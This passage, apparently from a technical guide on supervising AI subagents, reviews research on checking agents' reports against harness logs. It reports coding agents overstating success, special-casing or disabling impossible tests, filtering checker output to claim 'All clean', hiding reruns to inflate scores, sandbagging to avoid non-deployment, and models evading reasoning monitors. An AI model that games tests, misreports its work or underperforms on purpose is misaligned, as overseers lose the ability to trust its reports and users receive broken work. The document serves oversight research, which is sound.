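Telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source did not reliably help. The gap narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven models where it narrowed, the main reason was that unstated influence from user messages rose. The tests inserted the tool calls in advance, so the models did not choose what to look up. The tests also measured only whether the reasoning stated a decision, not whether it determined the answer.

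Training may improve on this. *CRoS* (2026) gives examples in which a new training reward led models to acknowledge hints more explicitly. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into models' reasoning and found that how much the answer depends on the reasoning varies with the difficulty of the task. OpenAI warns that its Astra models could evade monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions, a warning based largely on tests that instructed the models to do so.

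### The case for using it anyway

An explanation can be incomplete and still help someone predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this in a way that resembles the reconstruction test. One model made a decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. A second model then predicted the first model's decision on a similar case, once with the explanation and once without. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

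gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Using the models' written reasoning instead of the explanations they gave to users led to the same conclusion.

To test whether any plausible explanation would help the second model, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had made the same decision. The original explanations gave a gain 1.7 to 4.3 points higher than the replacements did, so they seem to contain some information specific to the model that wrote them. But the replacements still provided most of the benefit.

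Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue towards four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The decisions were simple, with two options, and the models had no clear incentive to mislead.

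A supervisor can learn more from what a subagent's reasoning contains than from what it omits. If the tutoring subagent wrote "p = 0.61 is disappointing, so I'll try without the small schools", the supervisor has good reason to suspect selection. If the subagent gave only noisy scores as its reason, the p-value may still have influenced it, and the supervisor would have to rerun the decision with a different p-value to find out.

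## Checking the subagent's account against an independent log

The tutoring subagent's reason for dropping the small schools appears only in its own account. The harness's log independently shows that the code for model 5 excluded schools with fewer than 50 pupils. A supervisor who has both records can check the account against the log.

### What each record misses

The harness logs each action as it happens, so the record doesn't depend on the subagent's memory or on how generously it describes its work. But the log doesn't show why the subagent acted, what it doubted or how it interpreted the results. Only the subagent can report these, though its account, like its written reasoning, may be incomplete. It can also describe its own actions incorrectly.

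A subagent's report will leave out most of its actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with the logs of thousands of real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. Reports were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete when the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a supervisor can't use a sparse report as a sign that something went wrong.

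A report may also describe the plan instead of the work. The researchers reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated:

repair = C(report, plan) − C(report, log)

C is the share of the report's sequence that also appears, in the same order, in the plan or log being compared with it. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only reads and edits. If it reports all three steps, all three match the plan but only two match the log, so repair is 3/3 − 2/3, or about 0.33. Median repair across 2,327 sessions was zero, but repair tended to rise as agents departed further from their plans. Part of that trend follows from the definition, because if the log contains the whole plan in order, the report can't match the plan better than it matches the log.

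The log also needs interpreting. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, tested Claude models on small programming tasks from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that includes versions of tasks whose tests no correct solution can pass. Every pass on those versions is therefore a cheat. The agents cheated 55 times, always by writing code that treated the failing test as a special case. Fixed rules applied to the log and file changes caught 27 of these cheats, while a model that read the full record caught all 55.

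But the log did record actions that the finished files didn't show. In three runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 disabled the impossible test, ran the tests and then restored it. In 5 of 40 runs in a later pilot, it wrote a report claiming success before running any tests, then corrected the report after the tests failed. Ghosh used his own logging tool, and the tasks were much simpler than most delegated work.

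### Unfaithful reports in real coding sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of these episodes. That share grew over time, although the overall rate of episodes fell.

Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of the self-reporting problems for *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They kept cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was inaccurate or unsupported. This left 395 claims, but for 56 of them the records didn't establish what had really happened. The researchers sorted the other 339 into four categories:

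| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | It reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, when it had grown to 10. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | It blamed one audio component for silence without isolating the cause. |
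| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | It reported that a new fix was running well, but the health check was for the previous version. |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category. Of the claims that overstated success, 110 concerned incomplete work, and 71 concerned software that failed under a condition the agent had promised to handle. In another 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked.

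Those percentages describe problems that a user noticed and the agent admitted, so they don't show how often reports are unfaithful. To measure that, Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 sessions and took one report from each where they could. Of the 435 reports that remained after checking, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established. A missing test alone wasn't enough.

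All the sessions came from public repositories whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so the rate could differ inside companies or for research tasks. The true rate in this sample could also be higher than 37.24%, because the researchers left some claims unresolved but kept those reports in the total.

Claims of success deserve the most checking. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted claims in nine final reports, and in all nine the agent claimed to have finished. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted failure or partial completion.

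### A database fix that did nothing

A case from Yang and colleagues shows why it isn't enough to check that an agent did the work. A user asked an agent to repair a program that kept failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, then reported that the change "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program needed them.

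The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent looked at the routine again and found that it split the database commands into chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk began with one, so the routine created no tables.

A harness log could have confirmed that the agent edited the right file and added the calls. To support the claim about the tables, the log would also need an entry from after the edit showing the tables in the database or the server starting without errors. Without such an entry, the agent could truthfully report only that it had added the calls and that someone still needed to check for the tables.

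Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found the same gap in other sessions. One agent reported "All tests pass" although it had searched the test files but never run them. They recommend linking a claim about an action to the tool call that performed it, and a claim about an outcome to the action that verified it. A harness could flag every outcome claim with no verifying action.

### A detector for unfaithful claims

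Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with the trace that preceded it. It picks out the checkable claims, looks for evidence in the trace and labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, with an excerpt and a reason. The four categories guide what it looks for. For the baseline, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims.

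The researchers tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports:

| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

An F1 score combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

FaithDetector's F1 was 88.91% for unfaithful claims and 97.21% for faithful ones, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Faithful claims are easier to recognise, so a supervisor should pay more attention to the F1 for unfaithful claims. The detector missed about one unfaithful claim in eight.

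FaithDetector also raised some false alarms. One agent reported that an installation command had created a file, as that command normally does. The researchers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had checked that the file existed. The scores measure agreement with the researchers' own labels, and the researchers warn that the labels and the detector may share errors. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the four categories and how much from the more structured instructions.

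Other model-based checkers may do much worse. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether log entries supported agents' claims. In a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 67% and a human reader accepted 36%. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. A supervisor should test any automatic checker on some hand-labelled claims before relying on it.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would probably pass the tutoring report. The subagent wrote that the programme raised scores by about 6 points with p = 0.03, and the log contains a model with exactly that result. The subagent made no claim about the other 11 models, so the detector would find no contradiction between the report and the log.

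### Research write-ups that omit the reruns

Two AI agents omitted this kind of information in a test by the research group Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU hours to invent a new method for training language models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved none.

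Both agents reported better results than that. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measurements, while Sol didn't mention its reruns at all.

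Reporting only the best of several runs can inflate a score substantially. Suppose a method does nothing, but its score varies from run to run, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of ten independent runs will score about 1.5 points above the method's mean.

Owen and Bye add that the write-ups barely acknowledged the existing work behind the agents' methods and described those methods in detail even though they did little. They conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". Checking each claim could therefore miss the problem, but a count of training runs from the harness, printed beside the best score, would have given a reader reason to be suspicious.

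### How training shapes reports

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores each attempt and the agent becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. If the grader relies on the agent's report, the agent can raise its score by writing a better report without doing better work.

Suppose an honest report of partial success earns a reward of 0.3, while a false claim of full success earns 1 if the grader believes it and 0 if not. If the grader believes false claims more than 30% of the time, they earn more on average than honest reports, and training will favour them even if nobody intended to reward dishonesty.

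Yang and colleagues cite a similar case. Developers trained a model called Qwen-AgentWorld to predict what an agent's tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised the grader's scores without making the predictions more accurate. Some graders are harder to mislead, and in another test that Yang and colleagues cite, persuasive responses that contained no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

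There is less evidence about whether ordinary training causes unfaithful reports by coding agents. According to Yang and colleagues, Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards favour correct code and responses that sound complete, because honest reporting is harder to measure. Yang and colleagues say this hypothesis still needs testing.

They propose scoring the report separately from the task. An evaluator could keep the work the same and compare three reports on it: one that overstates the result, one that is accurate and one that hedges everything. All three should get the same task score, but only the accurate one should get a high reporting score. The hedged report matters because an agent penalized only for false claims can avoid the penalty by saying almost nothing. They also warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

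### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different way to separate the two scores. After the model gives its main answer, it receives a request for a second output, called a confession, which has three parts:

- every explicit or implicit instruction that the answer should have followed;
- an assessment of whether it followed each one;
- any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

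A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep any reward from cheating and get more for admitting it. The grader doesn't need to know in advance whether the model cheated.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model had a 4.4% chance of breaking an instruction and then not confessing. The share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher, because the 4.4% is out of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If the model broke instructions half the time, that share would be 8.8%.

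In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the model's main answers and its confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whatever its real length, and the grader often accepted the labels. As training continued, the grader became worse at detecting failures in the main answers, but the confessions became more accurate, eventually reporting nearly 100% of the failures.

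*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why honest confessions might earn more reward than false ones even with a weak grader. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns more. When the model is then asked to confess, a false denial might also fool the grader half the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and the grader can easily verify this. If the grader accepts honest confessions more than half the time, confessing honestly earns more than denying.

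Their follow-up also compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, the training made it more likely to state that it had failed an instruction, instead of saying it was unsure. The result was the opposite in a test that told the model it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, a situation in which some models answer badly on purpose. After training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit, so a supervisor would not have learned why it gave them.

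Both posts describe early, small-scale work. When a model failed to confess, it was usually because it didn't realise it had done anything wrong. This seriously limits how well confessions can reveal process-induced errors. The tutoring subagent could confess to fitting 12 models, but it couldn't confess that its three articles shared a source if it had never noticed. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may answer a confession's questions honestly but not mention problems that nobody thought to ask about.

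Asking for a report can help even without confession training. In Ghosh's experiment, agents were asked for a final report covering what they had changed, why, and "anything they should know", and they named their special-case code in all 55 cases where they cheated. When nobody asked, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52 cases, mostly because they wrote no text for the user. The difference may be smaller in delegated work, because a subagent always writes a final message. Ghosh also notes that the wording of the request invites disclosure.

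An admission can also be false. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations, in 17.5% to 20% of its answers to relevant questions. For two Qwen models, the rate was at most 2.5%. *AuditBench* (2026) found that developers can also train models to admit hidden behaviours less often. A supervisor should therefore check an admission against the log, like any other part of the report.

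### Who should record what

Yang and colleagues propose that an agent should give evidence whenever it claims that work is finished or that software works. It would name the version of the work, the conditions under which it checked the claim, the record that supports the claim and anything it hasn't verified. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plugin in isolation, using a simulated client. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung at the next attempt. A better report would have given the test result and said that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real program.

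For the tutoring programme, such a report might read: "Model 9 of 12 gave 6 points (p = 0.03), using only schools with at least 50 pupils (log entry 30). The planned model gave 1 point (p = 0.61, log entry 22). One dataset did not load. I did not open the evaluation that appeared in my first search." Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether reports like this improve supervisors' decisions.

The harness can fill in much of this record:

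| Field | Who fills it in | Mismatch that should trigger a review |
|---|---|---|
| Searches, documents opened, models fitted, file changes, errors and times | Harness | The report gives a different number or action, or omits attempts that could change the conclusion |
| Results of final tests | Harness, by running them on the finished work | A test fails, or the report describes a different version |
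| The log entry behind each claim | Subagent, with the harness checking that the entry exists | There is no such entry, or the subagent changed the work afterwards |
| Conditions checked, and what remains unverified | Subagent | The claim covers more than the conditions did |
| Reasons, alternatives and doubts | Subagent, before it acts | The subagent wrote the reason after seeing the result |
| Instructions broken and shortcuts taken | Subagent, in a separate answer after the report | The log shows a shortcut that the subagent did not admit, or contradicts one that it did |

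The harness should run the final tests itself because an agent can affect what reaches the log. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent ran a code checker, kept only the lines of output that contained the word "Checked", and then reported "All clean". The remaining line showed that the checker had run, not whether it had found errors. Since the agent filtered the output inside its own command, a log of the command's result would contain only the filtered version.

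It also makes sense to tell the subagent that the harness is keeping a log. When Ghosh added the sentence "This session is recorded." to Sonnet 5.5's instructions, the number of tasks it cheated on fell from 22 of 60 to 6. A direct instruction not to write special cases for the tests reduced the number to 1. Neither addition had much effect on the number of honest solutions to ordinary tasks.

A mismatch warrants a closer look, but it doesn't prove that the report is false. The subagent may have run a test through a script that the harness didn't recognise, or the harness may have misread the log. Ghosh's software at first treated a failed test as a pass if a later command on the same line succeeded. The supervisor can ask the subagent which log entry supports its claim, then read that entry or repeat the check. If neither supports the claim, the orchestrator should mark it as unverified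 before using it.

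## Choosing how much to send upward

To check a subagent's account against the log, somebody has to read at least part of the log. An orchestrator with eight subagents can't read eight logs closely and still do its own work, so the developer has to decide how much of each run reaches it. There are four main options:

| Option | What the orchestrator receives about the tutoring programme | Works best when |
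|---|---|---|
| Result only | "Yes, by about 6 points" | It can test the answer itself |
| Structured report | The answer, with fixed fields for attempts, coverage and doubts | The developer knows which faults are likely |
| Report with links | The same fields, each pointing to numbered entries in a stored trace | A few answers will need a closer look, but nobody knows which |
| Full trace | All the searches, documents, models, files and written reasoning | The run is short, or a separate reviewer can read it |

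A bare result is often enough. If a subagent reports which file defines a function, the orchestrator can open the file to check, and it doesn't matter how the subagent found it. The orchestrator has no similar way to check the tutoring answer.

A structured report makes it harder to leave things out, because an empty field is easy to notice, while a paragraph looks complete even if it omits a failed dataset. But the fields cover only the faults that somebody anticipated. A developer who had never seen three articles repeat one press release probably wouldn't add a field for shared sources.

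Links add few tokens and let the supervisor decide later what to read. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) distinguishes a session from the model's context window. Links depend on this distinction, because the stored record of a session can be far longer than anything the orchestrator has to read.

Links are also more useful if each important action has its own tool. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) points out that a general command-line tool gives the harness only a string of text, while a dedicated tool gives it structured arguments that it can log, trace and replay. A reviewer could then go straight to the 12 calls that fitted a model, instead of searching every command the subagent ran.

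The full trace is the only option that can expose a fault nobody thought to ask about, provided that somebody reads it well.

### Two runs that return the same sentence

Suppose two subagents investigate the tutoring programme, and both return the sentence "The programme raises reading scores by about 6 points." The first opened the evaluation that found no measurable difference and set it aside because it covered a different age group. The second never opened it. The orchestrator should trust the first answer more, but it can't tell the two apart.

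Information theory can express this loss exactly. Let E be whether the subagent skipped the opposing evidence, X the trace and Z the report. The mutual information between E and Z is the amount by which reading the report reduces uncertainty about the error:

I(E; Z) = H(E) − H(E | Z)

H(E) is the supervisor's uncertainty, in bits, before reading the report, and H(E | Z) is the average uncertainty afterwards. If half of all runs skip the evaluation, H(E) is 1 bit. The trace lists the documents opened, so it removes all the uncertainty, and I(E; X) is 1 bit. If every run returns the same sentence, the report removes none of it, and I(E; Z) is 0.

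A theorem called the data processing inequality sets the upper limit. If the subagent writes its report from the trace alone, then:

I(E; Z) ≤ I(E; X)

The report can't contain more information about the error than the trace does, unless the subagent also draws on something outside the trace, such as reasoning that the harness didn't save. Summarising can lose information, and even a more capable orchestrator can't recover from the report what the subagent left out.

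A report can lose all information about the error and still convey the subagent's answer completely. Let Y be that answer. A report is sufficient for the answer if I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X), which means that the rest of the trace adds no information about what the subagent concluded. The sentence about 6 points is sufficient because it states the answer in full. A developer who shortens reports until the orchestrator starts getting answers wrong could therefore remove all the evidence of process errors long before noticing any change.

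Most real reports fall somewhere between the two extremes. Suppose subagents that read the evaluation mention it 60% of the time, and those that skipped it never do. Then 30% of all reports mention the evaluation, and the orchestrator knows that those runs examined it. Among the other 70%, the chance that the subagent skipped it is 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 71%. The remaining uncertainty in those cases is about 0.86 bits, so:

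I(E; Z) = 1 − 0.7 × 0.86 ≈ 0.4 bits

The content of a report can matter much more than its length. An orchestrator that assumed the worst whenever a report didn't mention the evaluation would be right 80% of the time. Adding the field "Contrary results left unopened: 1" would take a few tokens, and the orchestrator would then be right every time, provided that the harness filled in the field correctly.

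### Measuring what a summary keeps

*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measured mutual information in a simpler version of the same arrangement. A small language model, the compressor, summarized a long document for a given question. A second and usually larger model, the predictor, answered the question from the summary alone. The measurement was meant to show how good a summary was without testing it on every task.

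Their estimate compares how likely the compressor was to write a summary from the real document with how likely it was to write the same summary from other documents:

information ≈ average of log [ p(summary, given its own document) ÷ mean of p(summary, given each of the N documents) ]

Suppose there are 100 patient records. If a summary could have come from only one of them, the ratio is 100 and the summary carries log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. That is the most this method can measure with 100 records. A summary such as "The patient attended several appointments" might be equally likely for every record, in which case the ratio is 1 and the summary carries no information about which record it came from.

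Compressors with 1 to 3 billion parameters sometimes assigned high probabilities to nonsense, so the researchers used a different model, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to calculate the probabilities in most tests.

Larger compressors produced shorter and better summaries. Compared with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, the 7-billion-parameter version was 1.6 times as accurate and 4.6 times as concise, and it conveyed 5.5 times as much information per token. On synthetic patient records, the larger model needed only 1.3% more computation per summary because its summaries were much shorter.

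Improving the compressor also helped more than improving the predictor. On the patient records, enlarging the compressor from about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy by 60%, compared with 12% for enlarging the predictor from 70 billion to 405 billion. Sending simple jobs to a cheaper subagent may therefore not be worth the savings if the subagent also decides what the orchestrator reads.

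Surprisingly, accuracy and mutual information hardly changed when the researchers asked for summaries of three, six or nine sentences. In a test on web pages, summaries with more mutual information went with lower perplexity (r = −0.84), meaning that a model could predict the text better. In question answering, accuracy rose with the amount of information per token.

These results come from older models, most of which did not reason in writing before answering. The compressors summarised documents that somebody else had chosen. He et al. set out to predict task performance, which is a different problem from detecting errors in how the work was done.

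The estimate rises with any detail that distinguishes one document from another, so a summary full of names, dates and figures can score close to the maximum without mentioning the fact a supervisor needs. Whether a subagent skipped the evaluation adds at most 1 bit, and a developer watching the total could easily fail to notice if a summary left it out.

The accuracy score also depends only on the final answer. If the tutoring programme really adds 6 points, a subagent that found this by choosing the best of 12 models would get full marks.

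Each compressor also wrote its summary for a particular question. A subagent asked only "Does the programme raise reading scores?" has no reason to mention that a dataset failed to load. An orchestrator that wants to know about the process has to ask about it too.

A developer who wants reports that expose errors in how the work was done therefore needs a separate test. The developer would give a reviewer different amounts of the record from runs with known faults and measure how many faults the reviewer finds.

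### Auditing AI-written research with and without the logs

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, ran a test of this kind on Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two AI scientist systems that carry a research project from first idea to written paper. Both systems worked on an invented puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes, so they couldn't rely on published results.

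The researchers looked for four faults:

- inappropriate benchmark selection, or choosing easier tests that make a method look good;
- data leakage, or letting test data into training;
- metric misuse, or reporting a measure because it gives a flattering result;
- post-hoc selection, or trying several methods on the test data and reporting the best.

For each fault, they collected 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. People labelled the projects in advance. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged every project under two conditions. In one condition, it received the task description, the finished paper and instructions for detecting the fault. In the other, it also received the logs and the code. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

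| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Faults caught, paper alone | Faults caught with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% | 87% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80% | 47% | 83% |
| Metric misuse | 49% | 73.5% | 42% | 76% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70% | 32% | 67% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74% | 47% | 78.3% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. It wrongly flagged 44.3% of sound projects with only the paper and 30% with the full record. The mutual information between its overall verdicts and whether a project was faulty was about 0.0005 bits with only the paper and about 0.18 bits with the full record, out of a possible 1 bit. These figures are lower bounds on the information in the material, because a better auditor might have extracted more in either condition.

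Post-hoc selection, the fault most like what the tutoring subagent did with its 12 models, was the hardest to catch. The auditor found a third of the cases when it had only the paper and two-thirds when it had the full record.

A separate experiment by Luo and colleagues shows why the paper reveals so little. Each system had to choose the best of five candidate experiments. The researchers ranked the candidates by their training and validation scores, then swapped the test scores so that the worst candidate had the best one. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the lowest-ranked candidate with the original test scores, but chose it 49% of the time after the swap. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. A reader of the finished paper would see one good test score and nothing about the other four candidates.

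The papers omitted other decisions too. In one run, Agent Laboratory made up its own dataset instead of using the one supplied. It wrote in its log that it did this to allow faster training or prototyping, but it didn't disclose the change in the paper.

The improvement from 51% to 74% may be larger than a supervisor would get in practice. Data leakage and metric misuse showed the largest gains, of 34.5 and 24.5 points, but they were rare or absent in the systems' own work. The researchers therefore added them to existing projects by hand, and for leakage they edited the logs to match. The other two faults showed gains of 15 and 16.5 points, which are still unlikely to be due to chance. If the logs and code made no difference, a gap of 15 points on 200 projects would appear only about 0.2% of the time.

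The auditor also knew which fault to look for, and half of the projects had it. Suppose instead that 100 of 1,000 projects are faulty. At the same rates, the auditor would catch 47 of them from the papers and wrongly flag 399 sound ones. With the logs and code, it would catch 78 and wrongly flag 270. Even then, only about 22% of its warnings would be correct, so a supervisor should treat each one as a reason to check further.

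The study tested only one auditing model, which is now old, and compared only the two extremes. It doesn't show whether the logs or the code helped more with each fault, or how much of the gain would remain with a structured report of 1,500 tokens. But the result is consistent with the experiment by Miao and colleagues, in which reviewers who saw only a paper-like summary passed most of the analyses.

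### When a long trace gets in the way

Traces help a lot, but reading all of them can add a great deal of text to an orchestrator's context. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a case where an orchestrator received full traces by accident. Garg, a software engineer, was using Claude Code to restructure part of a program, with four subagents running at once. The orchestrator suggested checking on them, and Garg agreed. Instead of a short status message, the tool returned one subagent's raw transcript, which ran to tens of thousands of tokens. A second check did the same.

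The text then stayed in the orchestrator's context for the rest of the session. If a transcript has 30,000 tokens and the orchestrator takes another 40 turns, the model processes 1.2 million extra tokens. Anthropic charges only 10% of the normal input price for text cached from an earlier turn, which would reduce the bill to the equivalent of 120,000 tokens. But the old text still takes up some of the model's attention, even when it is cached.

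The orchestrator told Garg that these checks had used more resources than the duplicated work of all four subagents. Garg had no token counts to confirm this and treats it as a hypothesis. The incident still led to a sensible standing rule that the orchestrator should never fetch a full transcript to answer a simple question.

Some benchmark results also favour shorter inputs. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4.6 filter its tools' output before reading it, and accuracy rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. In the study by He and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote research reports from web pages that a smaller model had condensed. These reports scored 2.3% higher than those it wrote from the full pages, at 28.1% of the price.

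This evidence is all about doing a task or the space it takes up. None of it measures whether a supervisor with a long trace misses faults in someone else's work, and Luo and colleagues found that their auditor caught more with the longer record. The findings are compatible because the auditor had one project to judge and one fault to look for, while Garg's orchestrator was coordinating four subagents and had to remember the design decisions behind the whole session. A long trace should therefore usually go to a reviewer that starts with an empty context and can be discarded afterward.

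### A budget for eight subagents

Suppose the orchestrator preparing the schools briefing has eight subagents, and each produces a trace of 60,000 tokens. It could read the following amounts:

| What the orchestrator reads | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Eight bare results | 8 × 50 | 400 |
| Eight structured reports | 8 × 1,500 | 12,000 |
| Eight reports and five excerpts from the traces | 8 × 1,500 + 5 × 2,000 | 22,000 |
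| Eight full traces | 8 × 60,000 | 480,000 |

Reports with excerpts take up 22,000 tokens, less than 5% of the 480,000 in the full traces. The difference is greater if attention weakens with the number of token pairs, because the full traces contain about 476 times as many pairs.

The excerpts total 10,000 tokens, or about 2% of the traces, so the orchestrator has to choose them well. A random 2,000-token excerpt covers about 3% of one trace and would probably miss a single bad decision. With links, the orchestrator can ask for the 12 rows that describe the tutoring models or the first page of search results, either of which would probably fit in one excerpt. But if the subagent chooses every link, it may direct the orchestrator only to its best work, so the orchestrator should pick some excerpts independently.

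A structured report of 1,500 tokens need not be longer than an ordinary one. It has less narrative and more information about what the subagent tried and missed.

The developer could also have eight separate reviewers each read one full trace and return a 300-token verdict. The orchestrator would then read 12,000 + 2,400 = 14,400 tokens, but the system would process another 480,000. Each verdict is also another summary, and reports can lose more information as they pass through several levels.

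### Keeping the work in one agent

An orchestrator can avoid the hand-off by doing the work itself. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argues for this in most coding work in a session described in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025).

His example is a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One subagent builds the background and another makes the bird, and each has only the main agent's instructions. The first might produce scenery in the style of Super Mario, while the second draws a bird from another game. Each part could be well made, but the two wouldn't fit together.

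Yan attributes the problem to implicit decisions. An agent makes choices about style, structure and edge cases as it works, often without mentioning them, and another agent may make different ones. He recommends sharing full traces, so that every agent sees what the others have read and done. Sharing traces still fails when agents work at the same time, because they can't see decisions the others haven't made yet, so he prefers to have them work one after another.

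The same could happen in the schools briefing. One subagent might measure reading gains in test points and another in months of progress, and one might leave out small schools. Each report could be accurate, but the orchestrator would be comparing results that don't mean the same thing. Yan warns that even read-only subagents can return conflicting information, which the main agent has to resolve without the full context.

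Anthropic has since advised some customers to use fewer subagents. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), published in October, discusses when to fold subagents back into the main agent. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, it recommends a single agent that loads instructions and finds tools only when it needs them. The reasons include the following:

- Every hand-off is a summary, and details get lost in it.
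- Teams in the same company build overlapping subagents with no clear owner.
- Each team adds rules to the instructions until the rules contradict one another.
- Each team tests its own part, and nobody measures the overall result.

In Anthropic's customer projects, the single agent often gave better results and was usually cheaper and faster. One customer measured roughly twice the speed of its earlier system. But the customers are unnamed, and companies that ask for help may have started with unusually tangled systems.

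For a supervisor, the main advantage of a single agent is that it has seen its own failures. If the orchestrator had fitted the 12 tutoring models itself, it would know that the planned model gave 1 point and could consider that when weighing the finding against the rest of the briefing.

But a single agent still has to compress information. According to Yan, long tasks soon overflow the context window, and Cognition trained a model specifically to decide which details to keep. The person who asked for the briefing also gets a short final text, whichever agent did the work. A single agent can also be misled by the first document it opens, or choose the best of 12 results, and no separate agent would be there to notice.

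Delegation can also improve performance. Anthropic reports that letting Opus 4.6 create subagents improved its BrowseComp results by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. The gain is modest even though the task suits delegation, since many searches can proceed independently.

Cognition has moderated its position too, announcing in April 2026 that it had built a few multi-agent arrangements into Devin (Cognition, 2026). It says the kind that works is one where "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that several agents may read, search and advise but only one makes changes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) lists examples, including a coding agent that passes work back and forth with a separate reviewing agent.

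For the schools briefing, this suggests that one agent should make the closely connected decisions. The orchestrator could choose the outcome measure and the rule for excluding schools, then send subagents to search for evidence on each programme. Even if it does all the analysis itself, it should keep a separate reviewer, because an agent that has just chosen a model is poorly placed to question that choice.

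### What a summary must never leave out

A subagent has to leave out most of its trace, so it needs a rule for what to keep. A fact belongs in the report if it could change how far the supervisor trusts the answer and the supervisor couldn't infer it from the answer. That covers:

- the number of attempts, the rule for choosing among them and the result of the original plan;
- the strongest evidence against the answer, including anything the subagent found but didn't open;
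- searches, downloads and tests that failed, and anything the subagent didn't check;
- changes to the plan after the subagent had seen results;
- conditions that limit the main claim, such as "only schools with at least 50 pupils";
- sources that depend on one another;
- actions that nobody can reverse.

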